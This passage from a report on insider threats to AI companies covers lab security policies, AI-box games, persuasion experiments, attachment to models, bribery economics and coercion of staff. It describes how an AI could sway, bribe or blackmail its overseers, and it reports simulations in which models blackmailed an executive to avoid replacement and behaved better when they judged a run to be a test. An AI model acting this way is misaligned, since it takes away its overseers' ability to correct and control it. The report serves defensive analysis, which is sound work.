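RAND's levels first address insiders at level 3. A company at level 1 or 2 may train its staff and control their passwords, but it doesn't claim to stop an engineer who has decided to steal the weights. RAND advises companies that want to go further to keep copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, give fewer people access to the weights, and set up a programme dedicated to insider threats. Levels 4 and 5 are harder still because a state can recruit an employee or place one. RAND judged that no company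 could reach level 5 at the time, and that getting there would take years and need help from national security agencies.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale in its *Frontier Safety Framework*. In the 2025 versions, it recommended roughly level 2 security for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. By RAND's definitions, Google could protect a dangerous model at level 2 and still be unable to stop a determined thief on its own staff. Google may well do more than it recommends. In the Ding case, its ordinary corporate controls were fairly elaborate, but they failed against an employee with a legitimate reason to read the files.

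Anthropic was more explicit. In May 2025, shortly before it applied a stricter security standard to a new model, it amended its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from that standard's scope. Anthropic defined these insiders by access rather than skill, as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request more access. Many of them are operators in this report's sense, and they include the people with the most direct access to the weights.

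One argument for the exclusion is that securing the weights against people who must handle them for their jobs is the most expensive part of security, and a company that promises this before it can deliver it is making a false promise. Such people also still faced some controls. Anthropic said it required a second person to authorise access to weights and limited how fast data could leave its systems, which slows the transfer of a file as large as a frontier model. But a reader who saw only that the company had met its standard could easily have assumed that the standard covered its own engineers. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the 2025 wording shouldn't be taken as its present commitment.

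The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires security controls for models that reach its "High" capability level. It lists general practices, such as giving people only the access they need and using outside auditors. Unlike RAND, it doesn't match these practices to a class of attacker, so people outside OpenAI can't easily tell whether the controls should stop a systems administrator or only an external hacker.

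The EU's Code of Practice leaves companies less room on this point. Under its safety and security chapter, companies that sign must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. They also commit to running background checks on employees and contractors who have or might reasonably obtain access to unreleased weights, and on those who could reach the systems that control such access, including administrators who may never touch the weights. The code also calls for training staff to recognise and report insider threats, and for checking training data for signs of tampering. Companies may substitute other measures if these achieve the same end.

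Signatories must also report serious incidents. For a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including the theft of its weights, the first report is due to the EU's AI Office within five days of the company becoming aware of the model's involvement. This deadline can't shorten the time a company takes to discover a breach, and Google took 19 months to discover what Ding had done.

It wouldn't have applied to Ding in any case, since he took designs for chips and data centres. Alfozan allegedly wanted conversations. Only the Mistral leak involved weights, and the person responsible worked for another organisation. The rules concentrate on weights for a good reason, but the insiders taken to court so far apparently wanted knowledge, which many more employees hold and which is much harder to protect.

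### Executives who can override the controls

All these rules depend on a company's leaders wanting them to work. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group advises the chief executive, who makes the final decision or names someone else to make it, including whether to accept a remaining risk. A board committee oversees the process. Under Anthropic's policy as it stood that year, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy made the decision together.

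Somebody has to decide which risks to accept, and most of these decisions are ordinary business. But staff can't tell whether an executive is loosening a control for a good reason or a bad one. Ding had to hide his uploads, whereas an executive who has been persuaded, deceived or pressured can give an instruction openly, and honest staff will carry it out. Software that watches for unusual behaviour won't help much, because the engineer who makes the change is following a valid order.

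A worried employee's usual recourse is to tell someone more senior. Anonymous sources told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised concerns as far up as the board, and some of them concluded that speed mattered more to management. Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Neither he nor the anonymous sources accused any executive of disloyalty. But such complaints go to the people who chose the balance between speed and security and who set the security team's budget.

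Executives are also attractive targets. The recorder at OpenAI was in the executives' conference room, and prosecutors say Alfozan had been looking into their travel and their meetings with ministers. That information would be useful to anyone hoping to influence a company's decisions about an AI system, whether or not Alfozan meant to use it that way.

A company can reduce the danger somewhat by giving executives no direct permissions over models or weights, so that an override requires other people's help and leaves a record. It helps more if one of those people can refuse without losing their job. That usually means a board, an outside auditor or a regulator, though a board may have less power in practice than on paper. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly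 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to reinstate him and replace most of the directors who had removed him.

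## Could an AI persuade the people who oversee it?

People worried that an AI could talk its way out of confinement before any AI was able to try. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, was arguing online with people who thought a superhuman AI would be safe on sealed hardware with a single text channel to its programmers. They said they could always refuse to release it. In the first AI-box experiment, Yudkowsky offered to play the AI while one of them played its gatekeeper.

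### The AI-box games

Under Yudkowsky's rules, the two players type to each other for at least two hours. The gatekeeper has sole power to release the AI and may refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out, so tricks don't count, and neither do real-world bribes or threats. If the AI stays in, its player pays the gatekeeper a small sum. Both players keep the conversation secret and reveal only who won.

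Yudkowsky won the first two games, in March and July 2002, with $10 and then $20 at stake. He later wrote that he had played three more, after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first of these, lost the next two and stopped.

We can learn very little about real oversight from three releases in five games. Yudkowsky played the AI in all five, and nobody outside has seen the transcripts, so nobody can check whether the gatekeepers gave in for reasons that would move an engineer with real access. The first two gatekeepers were volunteers with an interest in superhuman AI, and giving in cost them the price of a meal. Yudkowsky did worse in the three later games, when more money was at stake, but three games are too few to show that the money made the difference. He himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Other people have played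 since, and one of them wrote *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, but published accounts may overrepresent releases because gatekeepers who refuse for two hours have less to write about.

The AI-box games show that someone who is sure he can't be persuaded may be wrong. They also leave out much of what protects a company. The gatekeeper can't consult real friends or insist on a committee, and nobody else has to approve the release. Yudkowsky suggested a version with several gatekeepers but said he didn't have time to run it.

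### What experiments have measured

The largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people as the audience. In three of them, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the researchers counted only changes in ratings beyond that group's as persuasion.

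The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on views (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
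| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them. This coaching cut the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1 (calculated slightly differently from the table), but the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

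In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift 21 pence above the control group's, while a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by less than 7 pence.

Most of the effect had worn off by September 2026, when the researchers followed up with 2,782 people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on views, or any remaining effect on donations.

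In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

Slow, covert persuasion has worked much less well. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's views vary), while the open conversation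 moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts amount to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no sign that the experimental results carry over to the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, expects real influence to be harder than the experiments suggest.

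That argument is good for voters but weaker for operators. Someone who reviews a model's alarms may have to read the model's explanation of why an alarm was false, and can't stop reading when it becomes tiresome. The covert chatbot also had to wait for an economic policy to come up in conversation, whereas engineers discuss a model's tools and permissions with it as part of their work. Models also sometimes try to persuade people without being told to. According to AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a model in a security test that summer tried to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

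### From an opinion to a breach

Nobody in these experiments risked anything by changing their mind. An operator who switches off a safeguard could lose her job or face prosecution, so donating £1 is a poor proxy for that decision. The AI that changes the most minds also may not change the most behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that conversations with AI led people to sign petitions and give money, but that effects on attitudes were a poor guide to effects on actions.

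The closest evidence on skilled staff comes from a trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic and its fellows programme. They asked 50 professional analysts to assess whether an advice scheme for farms was working and to recommend expanding or ending it. Each analyst worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. The task included four technical choices, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible answers. The researchers randomly chose which answer the agent would favour and did not tell the analysts. The agent had to argue honestly and give way if the data clearly supported the other answer.

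The analysts chose the agent's answer 86 per cent of the time, against the 50 per cent expected by chance. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that analysts who had already taken a side changed it in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed. When justifying their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

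The agent also had a coin-tossed preference on the final recommendation, and there its influence was much weaker. It moved the recommendation by 17 percentage points, which could be chance in a sample of 50. Yet the coin tosses together predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, because the technical choices had already shaped the result. (The researchers hadn't planned that last analysis in advance, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, notes that they registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started.)

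This is some way from a security breach, since both answers were reasonable, nobody had a rule to break, and the analysts had good grounds to trust the agent. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, puts the rate of serious errors at 55 per cent in analyses done without the agent and 6 per cent in those done with it. Wright adds that the analysts knew statistics but not farming, and that experienced farmers might have deferred less.

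But much of an operator's work consists of choices like these, such as whether an alarm is a false positive or whether the model needs a tool to finish the job. A model that would never persuade a reviewer to release it might still persuade them in most close cases, and small relaxations can add up here just as they can in code review.

Two features of an operator's job could make persuasion easier than it was in the experiments. First, the operator talks to the model repeatedly. The effect of a single conversation fades, but an operator has another one the next day, and Hackenburg and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Second, the operator may come to trust the model. The persuaders in their experiments were all strangers to the audience, whereas a model may have given an engineer sound advice for months. The human cases suggest that trust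 matters, since some of the spies in Herbig's data acted partly to please someone close to them.

Knowledge of the person being persuaded may matter less than people assume. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that messages tailored to the reader worked much better than one generic message. But a model that had worked with someone for a year would have far more information about her than the study's system had about its readers, so the question is still open.

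Other features of the job should make persuasion harder. Staff at AI companies know that models can be wrong or misaligned. Legal risk gives them a personal reason to refuse, at least when the request is plainly forbidden. Colleagues can tell them they are being foolish, a check the AI-box gatekeepers lacked. The benefit of expertise is uncertain. In the Anthropic trial, neither experience nor self-rated skill reliably reduced the agent's influence, but with only 50 analysts, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

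Averages can mislead because a model that talks to many operators needs only one of them to give in. Suppose a company has 200 operators, and a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of talking any given one into a serious breach. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gives in during a given year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. These inputs are invented, and no experiment comes close to measuring the real ones. An experiment with a few thousand members of the public can measure the average shift in opinion well but provide almost no evidence about the most persuadable engineer in a particular building.

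### Attachment to a model

Some people grow fond of a model and help it without its giving them any argument for doing so. The best-known case inside a company is Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's responsible AI group. In 2021 he began testing LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, for discriminatory language, and he came to believe that it was a person. He made that case to executives in April 2022, and they rejected it. He also found a lawyer for the model and took his complaints about Google to people in Congress. In June Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. He went to The Washington Post and published a transcript of his conversations with LaMDA, and Google dismissed him in July.

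Lemoine's job was to look for faults in the model, and he knew roughly how it worked, so neither of those things is a sure protection. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had reacted in this way. One in several hundred is a low rate, but LaMDA was a feeble system by today's standards and Google hadn't set out to make it persuasive. Lemoine also brought his own beliefs to the job, which he described as religious, so it is hard to say how much the conversations changed his mind and how much they confirmed it. (Conviction about AI rights is a separate route to helping a model.)

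How he used his access is more reassuring. He leaked information, but there is no public sign that he copied the model or loosened any control on it. He also told his managers what he believed months before he told the press, which gave them time to decide what access he should keep. An employee who kept the same beliefs private wouldn't have given them that warning.

The public's attachment to models is much better documented. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested, some comparing it to losing a friend, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. Users protested again when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, although by the company's count only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day.

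Those users couldn't change the model's permissions themselves, but in 2025 they successfully pressured the people who could. So a model's sympathisers can affect what happens to it without being insiders, and a company that wants to withdraw a popular model for safety reasons should expect the same resistance. The protests are weaker evidence about employees, because the people who missed GPT-4o had often used it as a companion, whereas an engineer works with one model after another and expects to replace each of them.

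OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. In a trial published that year, researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more reported greater loneliness and more emotional dependence on it, but this may be because lonely people used it more. Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for what it calls severe disempowerment, where the AI shapes someone's beliefs, values or actions so much that their own judgement is fundamentally compromised. Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations showed the potential for this.

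These rates describe customers, many of whom came for companionship or personal advice. The rate could be lower among people who configure models for a living, because they see how the models work, or higher, because they spend far more hours with them. AI companies could find out by surveying their staff, though an employee who is attached to a model might not admit it to an employer who can take the model away.

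### Defences and how well they work

Researchers have tested warnings more than any other defence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants first saw a card that stated the chatbot's persuasive aim and reproduced its instructions. Disclosing the aim made the chatbot less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a brief lesson before the conversation. Merely labelling a message as AI-written doesn't seem to help, according to earlier work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

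Operators already know they are talking to an AI, but they would also need to know when it is trying to influence them and why. A company can't tell them a misaligned model's aims, because it doesn't know them. The company could show a general warning before every conversation, but staff would probably stop noticing it.

Warnings can also make people resist good advice. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception discuss it with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. Portraying ChatGPT as politically biased made it less persuasive, even though it was right. An operator who distrusts everything a model writes would be safe from persuasion but would be a poor reviewer of its work.

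Staff training has a poor record against phishing, a related threat. At UC San Diego Health, Grant Ho and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months and reported in 2025 that trained staff had a failure rate only 1.7 per cent lower than untrained staff. Phishing is deception by a stranger, so the result may not apply to persuasion by a familiar system, but it gives reason to doubt that an annual course would help much. Teaching people to spot false statements may not be enough either. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, whether listeners suspected lying had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

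A company can do more by changing the conditions of the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited one version of the AI to messages about as long as the debaters' and sent at about the same speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. It was still as persuasive as a coached champion, but a company could easily try limiting the length of the explanations a model gives to the people who review alarms.

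A company can also limit private contact between operators and models by recording all their conversations, having a second person read some of them, and rotating staff so that no one spends a year alone with the same system. Nobody seems to have tested these measures on employees, but one study supports them indirectly. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. The AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and later corrections reversed the rise. A colleague who reads the conversation could correct the operator in the same way, provided that the operator's decision doesn't take effect immediately and that the model hasn't persuaded the colleague too.

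Costello and colleagues also found that telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. According to 凤凰网, Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the best case for both options or ask for the user's view first. These rules suit an honest model, but a misaligned one might not follow them, so the company has to enforce what it can from outside the model.

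Reviewers could, for example, record their own verdict on an alarm before they see the model's explanation. The company would then learn how often each reviewer changes their mind, though this wouldn't stop them from doing so, as the analysts' 60 per cent shows. It could also slip in test cases whose answers it already knows, much as security teams send fake phishing emails, and count how many reviewers accept a wrong but well-argued explanation.

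## Could an operator be bribed or coerced?

An operator who takes a bribe or gives in to a threat may open the network path while believing it is wrong, unlike one who has been persuaded that it is right. The most detailed recent evidence on how employees respond to such pressure comes from criminals' attempts to buy access to companies from the people who work there.

### Three attempts to buy an insider

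Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, paid a contractor called TaskUs to answer customers' questions from a service centre in Indore, India. Criminals bribed agents there to copy customers' details, then used the details to pose as Coinbase staff and trick customers into handing over their money. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) puts TaskUs workers' pay in India at $500 to $700 a month. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) reports a lawsuit's claim that the criminals paid $200, about a third of a month's wages, for each photo of a customer's account, and that one agent sometimes took 200 photos in a day.

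The lawsuit also alleges that this agent and an accomplice recruited colleagues, that team leaders took part, and that the thefts began in September 2024, about three months earlier than Coinbase has said. TaskUs disputes this and says it found only two employees who stole data, although it laid off 226 people at the centre in January 2025.

Coinbase's monitoring detected the improper access, according to the company's *Notice of Data Breach*, but the criminals still got data on more than 69,000 customers. They demanded $20 million from Coinbase. In *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), the company refused to pay and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions. The theft had cost Coinbase $307 million by its next earnings report, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reports an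 arrest that December.

Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, made a much larger offer. In July 2020 he contacted a Tesla employee he knew from 2016, then flew to the United States and paid for outings with the employee's friends. On 3 August he offered the man $500,000 to put malicious software on Tesla's network, so that Kriuchkov's group could copy the company's data and demand a ransom. The employee reported the offer to Tesla's security office, and the company told the FBI. The FBI was recording the two men's meetings by 7 August, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's complaint, *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020).

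The employee himself asked for the $1 million that news reports often give as the offer, and the group agreed to it at a recorded meeting. He also wanted $50,000 in advance. The group replied that it never paid in advance, then offered him roughly $10,000 in bitcoin, then postponed that payment. The FBI arrested Kriuchkov on 22 August. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to the roughly nine months he had already served, followed by deportation, according to the Associated Press' *Russian to be deported after failed Tesla ransomware plot*.

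The third target was Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent. In July 2025 a stranger offered him 15 per cent of any ransom in return for access to his work computer. The stranger claimed to recruit for Medusa, a ransomware gang, and apparently took Tidy for someone with high-level access to the BBC's systems. Tidy writes in *You'll never need to work again* that he consulted a senior editor and then played along for three days. The offer rose to 25 per cent, with a deposit of half a bitcoin, then worth about $55,000. When he stalled, the gang flooded his phone with requests to approve a login, hoping he would approve one by mistake or to make them stop. He called the BBC's information security team, which disconnected him from every BBC system and later restored his access with extra protection.

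### Why some accepted and others reported

Pay is the obvious difference, since the agents in Indore earned little and the others presumably earned much more. But it doesn't fully explain why the Tesla employee refused a sum that would have changed most people's lives. The FBI recorded his reasons as patriotism and a sense of obligation to his employer, and said he had not asked for payment. The agents in Indore may have felt less obligation to Coinbase, their employer's client.

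The requests were also different. Looking up a customer's account was part of an agent's ordinary work, and photographing the screen took seconds. The criminals offered payment per photo, so an agent could find out whether they would pay before taking much risk. The Tesla employee would have had to commit a serious crime first and trust strangers to pay afterwards.

The people around them may have mattered too. If the lawsuit is right that colleagues and team leaders were taking part, an honest agent in Indore had reason to wonder whom it was safe to tell. The Tesla employee could go to a security office, and did so within four days.

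Three cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. Tidy was hardly a real candidate, since he had a story to write and his editor knew about the approach from early on. Nobody has published how many agents in Indore turned the criminals down. People who quietly refuse an offer, or who accept and get away with it, leave no record. Both recruiters boasted of insiders at other companies, but they had good reason to exaggerate.

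### What a bribe has to exceed

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) gives the standard economic account of a bribed overseer. It describes an organisation with an owner, a worker, and a supervisor who sometimes learns something about the worker that the owner would want to know. A report would cost the worker money, so the worker will pay the supervisor up to that amount to stay silent. Tirole assumed that the supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it. He showed that the owner can do no better than to offer a contract that makes such a bribe not worthwhile, which means an honest report must be worth at least as much to the supervisor as the worker would pay for silence.

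A reviewer of a model's alarms is a supervisor in this sense, and the payment could come from the model or from anyone who wants the alarm ignored. A simplified version of the argument gives the price. Suppose an operator who reports an offer receives a reward R. If she accepts, she receives the bribe b, but there is a chance q that someone exposes her, and exposure would cost her L. That loss covers her job, her shares, her legal bills and whatever she would pay to stay out of prison. Accepting is worth b − qL on average, and reporting is worth R. So the bribe succeeds when

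b > R + qL

With a reward of $50,000, a 0.3 chance of exposure and a loss of $3 million, the threshold is $50,000 + 0.3 × $3,000,000, or $950,000. If the authorities would also confiscate the bribe, she would keep it only 70 per cent of the time, and the threshold would rise to about $1.36 million. These inputs are invented, but changing them shows how each defence affects the threshold.

| Situation | R | q | L | Threshold |
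|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator above | $50,000 | 0.3 | $3 million | $950,000 |
| The company doubles the reward | $100,000 | 0.3 | $3 million | $1 million |
| Better monitoring doubles the chance of exposure | $50,000 | 0.6 | $3 million | $1.85 million |
| She has twice as much to lose | $50,000 | 0.3 | $6 million | $1.85 million |
| A contractor with no reward and two years' pay to lose | $0 | 0.3 | $14,400 | $4,320 |

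A reward for reporting a bribe offer raises the threshold only by the reward's own value. A very large reward would also tempt people to invent or invite approaches, which can happen in practice even though Tirole's assumption about forgery excludes it. Coinbase offered a reward of this kind, $20 million, but announced it after the data had been taken. A modest, well-advertised reward is cheap, and its main use may be to show staff that the company wants to hear about offers.

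The threshold is the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss, so monitoring deters people with a lot to lose far more than people with little. The contractor in the last row earns $600 a month, and at $200 a photo, the criminals' payments pass her threshold at the 22nd photo. Raising her chance of exposure to 0.9 would only delay that to the 65th photo. The prospect of prison would add to her loss, but a company relying on badly paid contractors gets little deterrence from monitoring and would do better to limit how many records each one can open.

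Staff at the leading AI companies, though usually not contractors, often hold shares worth millions of dollars. These shares make them more expensive to bribe only if exposure would take the shares away. An employee who loses her job normally forfeits the shares she hasn't yet earned and keeps those she has, unless her contract lets the company reclaim them. She also keeps the money from any she has sold. The bribe needed therefore falls as she earns her shares, and it may be lowest just before she leaves, when she may still have full access.

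Equity also has a drawback that the formula doesn't capture. An alarm that delays a release may lower the value of the reviewer's shares, so she has some reason to dismiss the alarm even if nobody offers her a bribe.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that an operator knows her chance of exposure. In practice she has to guess, and recruiters work hard to lower her estimate. Kriuchkov told the Tesla employee that nobody would trace the software to him, and that an insider who had helped with a job three and a half years earlier still worked for the company he had betrayed. Tidy's contact promised to delete their chat. If the operator in the example believed her chance of exposure was 0.05, her threshold would drop from $950,000 to $200,000.

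The operator also has to believe that she will be paid. The $1 million that Kriuchkov's group agreed to is above the example's threshold, but an operator who thought she had a 50% chance of being paid would want $1.9 million. This mistrust protects companies, but a briber can get around it with a bitcoin deposit or by paying for each photo.

Debt can also make someone easier to bribe, because a person who needs money by Friday may give little weight to a prison sentence that might come in three years. Many of the spies in Herbig's data were in debt, and few earned much from spying. Tidy mentions a Brazilian IT worker whom police arrested for selling his login, which they say led to a loss of $100 million. According to press reports, he sold it for about 15,000 reais, or less than $3,000.

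A resentful employee can see the damage itself as part of the reward. Kriuchkov told the employee that his group could blame the attack on a colleague if there was someone the employee wanted "to teach a lesson". Other rewards are harder to value because they involve no cash. Ding's first known contact with the Chinese company that courted him was about a senior job, and Bergersen's handler raised the prospect of a partnership. A company that looks only for unexplained money would miss both offers.

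The formula also implies that anyone can be bribed at some price, and the Tesla employee is evidence against that. One could add a term for conscience, but nobody knows how to measure it before a bribe is offered. A company can at least avoid weakening it, since a worker who feels some obligation to her employer is harder to bribe than the formula predicts.

### Who would pay?

Criminal groups have the best-documented record of offering company staff money, but what they can pay depends on what they expect to earn. Kriuchkov said his group hoped to get $4 million from Tesla. It would have paid the employee $1 million of that, and Kriuchkov and the author of the software $250,000 each. A group planning to sell or ransom the weights of a leading model might expect to earn more and so could offer a larger bribe.

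States can pay bribes without needing to profit from them. On RAND's scale, a single bribe of $950,000 would use up nearly the whole budget of a level 3 attacker, while a leading state on a routine operation could afford ten such bribes. Historically, states have recruited insiders but seldom paid them close to that much, perhaps because they have rarely needed to. No court has yet found that a state paid an employee of an AI company for secrets, including in the cases of Ding and Alfozan.

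There is no public case of an AI system bribing one of its overseers. Such a bribe would most closely match Tirole's account, because the supervised party would be paying the supervisor. Getting money is not the main obstacle. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account, although its human creator still helped run it. Companies also let AI agents buy things on their behalf.

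Trust is probably the bigger obstacle. An operator would have to believe that the model could pay, that it would pay, and that nobody would read the offer in its logs. A model could more easily offer something that requires no money, such as doing the operator's work. A company can make bribes harder to pay with the controls it already uses for employees, by capping what an agent may spend and having a person approve new payees.

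### Threats

A threat lowers the bribe needed to get an operator's help, possibly to nothing. If refusing would bring her a harm she values at T, she does better by giving in when b + T > R + qL. In the Northern Bank robbery in Belfast in 2004, a gang held the families of two bank officials hostage, and neither man's salary nor his fear of prison could have outweighed that threat. Once an insider has taken a first payment, the briber can also blackmail him. Kriuchkov asked what would stop the Tesla employee from taking an advance and doing nothing, and the employee answered that the group would surely find some leverage over him.

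AI models have resorted to blackmail in simulations. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where the model could learn from company emails that the executive about to replace it was having an affair. When the model also had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent, DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent and GPT-4o in 15 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick never did. When the model faced replacement but had no conflicting goal, the rate was still 86 per cent for Claude Opus 4 but fell to zero for GPT-4.1. No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals.

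The setting was highly artificial. The researchers closed off the model's other options, placed the compromising facts close together, and revised the scenario until Anthropic's own models misbehaved in it. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. But the artificial setting may not have inflated the rates. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs it judged to be real and in 6.5 per cent of those it judged to be tests.

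Later Claude models did much better. Anthropic's September 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the behaviour had almost disappeared. But the model sometimes said that it seemed to be in a test, so part of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

All these rates count attempts, and no real person had to decide whether to give in. Coercion was rare among the American spies in Herbig's data. An AI system could still have an advantage over a human blackmailer, because it may already be able to read an operator's email, and she may ask it for personal advice. Anthropic recommends comparing what a model can read with what the people it deals with need to know. A company could go further and deny models access to the private messages and personnel files of the operators who oversee them.

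### Helping staff who are under threat

Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing ways to support threatened employees. The best evidence concerns taking away the blackmailer's leverage, and it comes from US security clearances. For decades the government treated homosexuality as a reason to deny a clearance, partly because it feared blackmail, but the policy itself gave blackmailers something to threaten people with. In 1995 a presidential order barred agencies from denying clearance on the basis of sexual orientation alone. Herbig counts the fading of that threat among the reasons coercion declined, although attitudes outside government were changing too.

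The same reasoning applies to debts, affairs and past drug use. An employee who can tell the security team about them without losing her job is much harder to blackmail. Cavanagh expected his debts to end his career, and he tried to sell secrets before anyone had asked about the debts. A company can't promise to overlook everything, but it can say in advance which problems it will help with.

The BBC's handling of Tidy is a useful example of what to do in the first hours. The BBC cut off his access, which left the gang with nothing to gain from him, and later restored it, so he didn't lose his job for reporting the approach. After a few days without a reply, the gang deleted its account and disappeared. This is one case, and the gang only wanted a login. This kind of response also depends on how the company treats the person, because an operator who expects suspension to end in dismissal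 has a reason to say nothing.

Violence is harder to deal with, because someone holding an operator's family hostage may not believe that she has lost her access. She needs a way to alert the police without the person threatening her noticing, and a safe place for her family to go. A company can arrange both in advance.

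## Would someone help an AI out of conviction, and how does that differ from whistleblowing?

An operator who acts from conviction doesn't need to be paid, and the risk of losing money may not stop her. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo only wanted to be free to warn people, but someone equally sure that her employer was wronging a model would be just as hard to deter. Among recent American spies, loyalty to a country or cause was the main motive about as often as money.

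Four beliefs could lead an operator to side with a model or turn against its controls: that the model is being treated unjustly, that AI should succeed humanity, that model weights should be public, and that the employer is the danger. People who publicly argue for these beliefs rarely tell anyone to break a rule.

### The beliefs and the people who hold them

A moral patient is a being whose interests matter for their own sake, such as a dog. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be moral patients, either because they are conscious or because they have a strong enough capacity to pursue their own goals. They ask companies to acknowledge the question, assess their models and prepare policies. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza had gone further in 2015, arguing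 that people who made an AI with a humanlike mind would owe it more than they owe a stranger, much as parents owe more to their own children.

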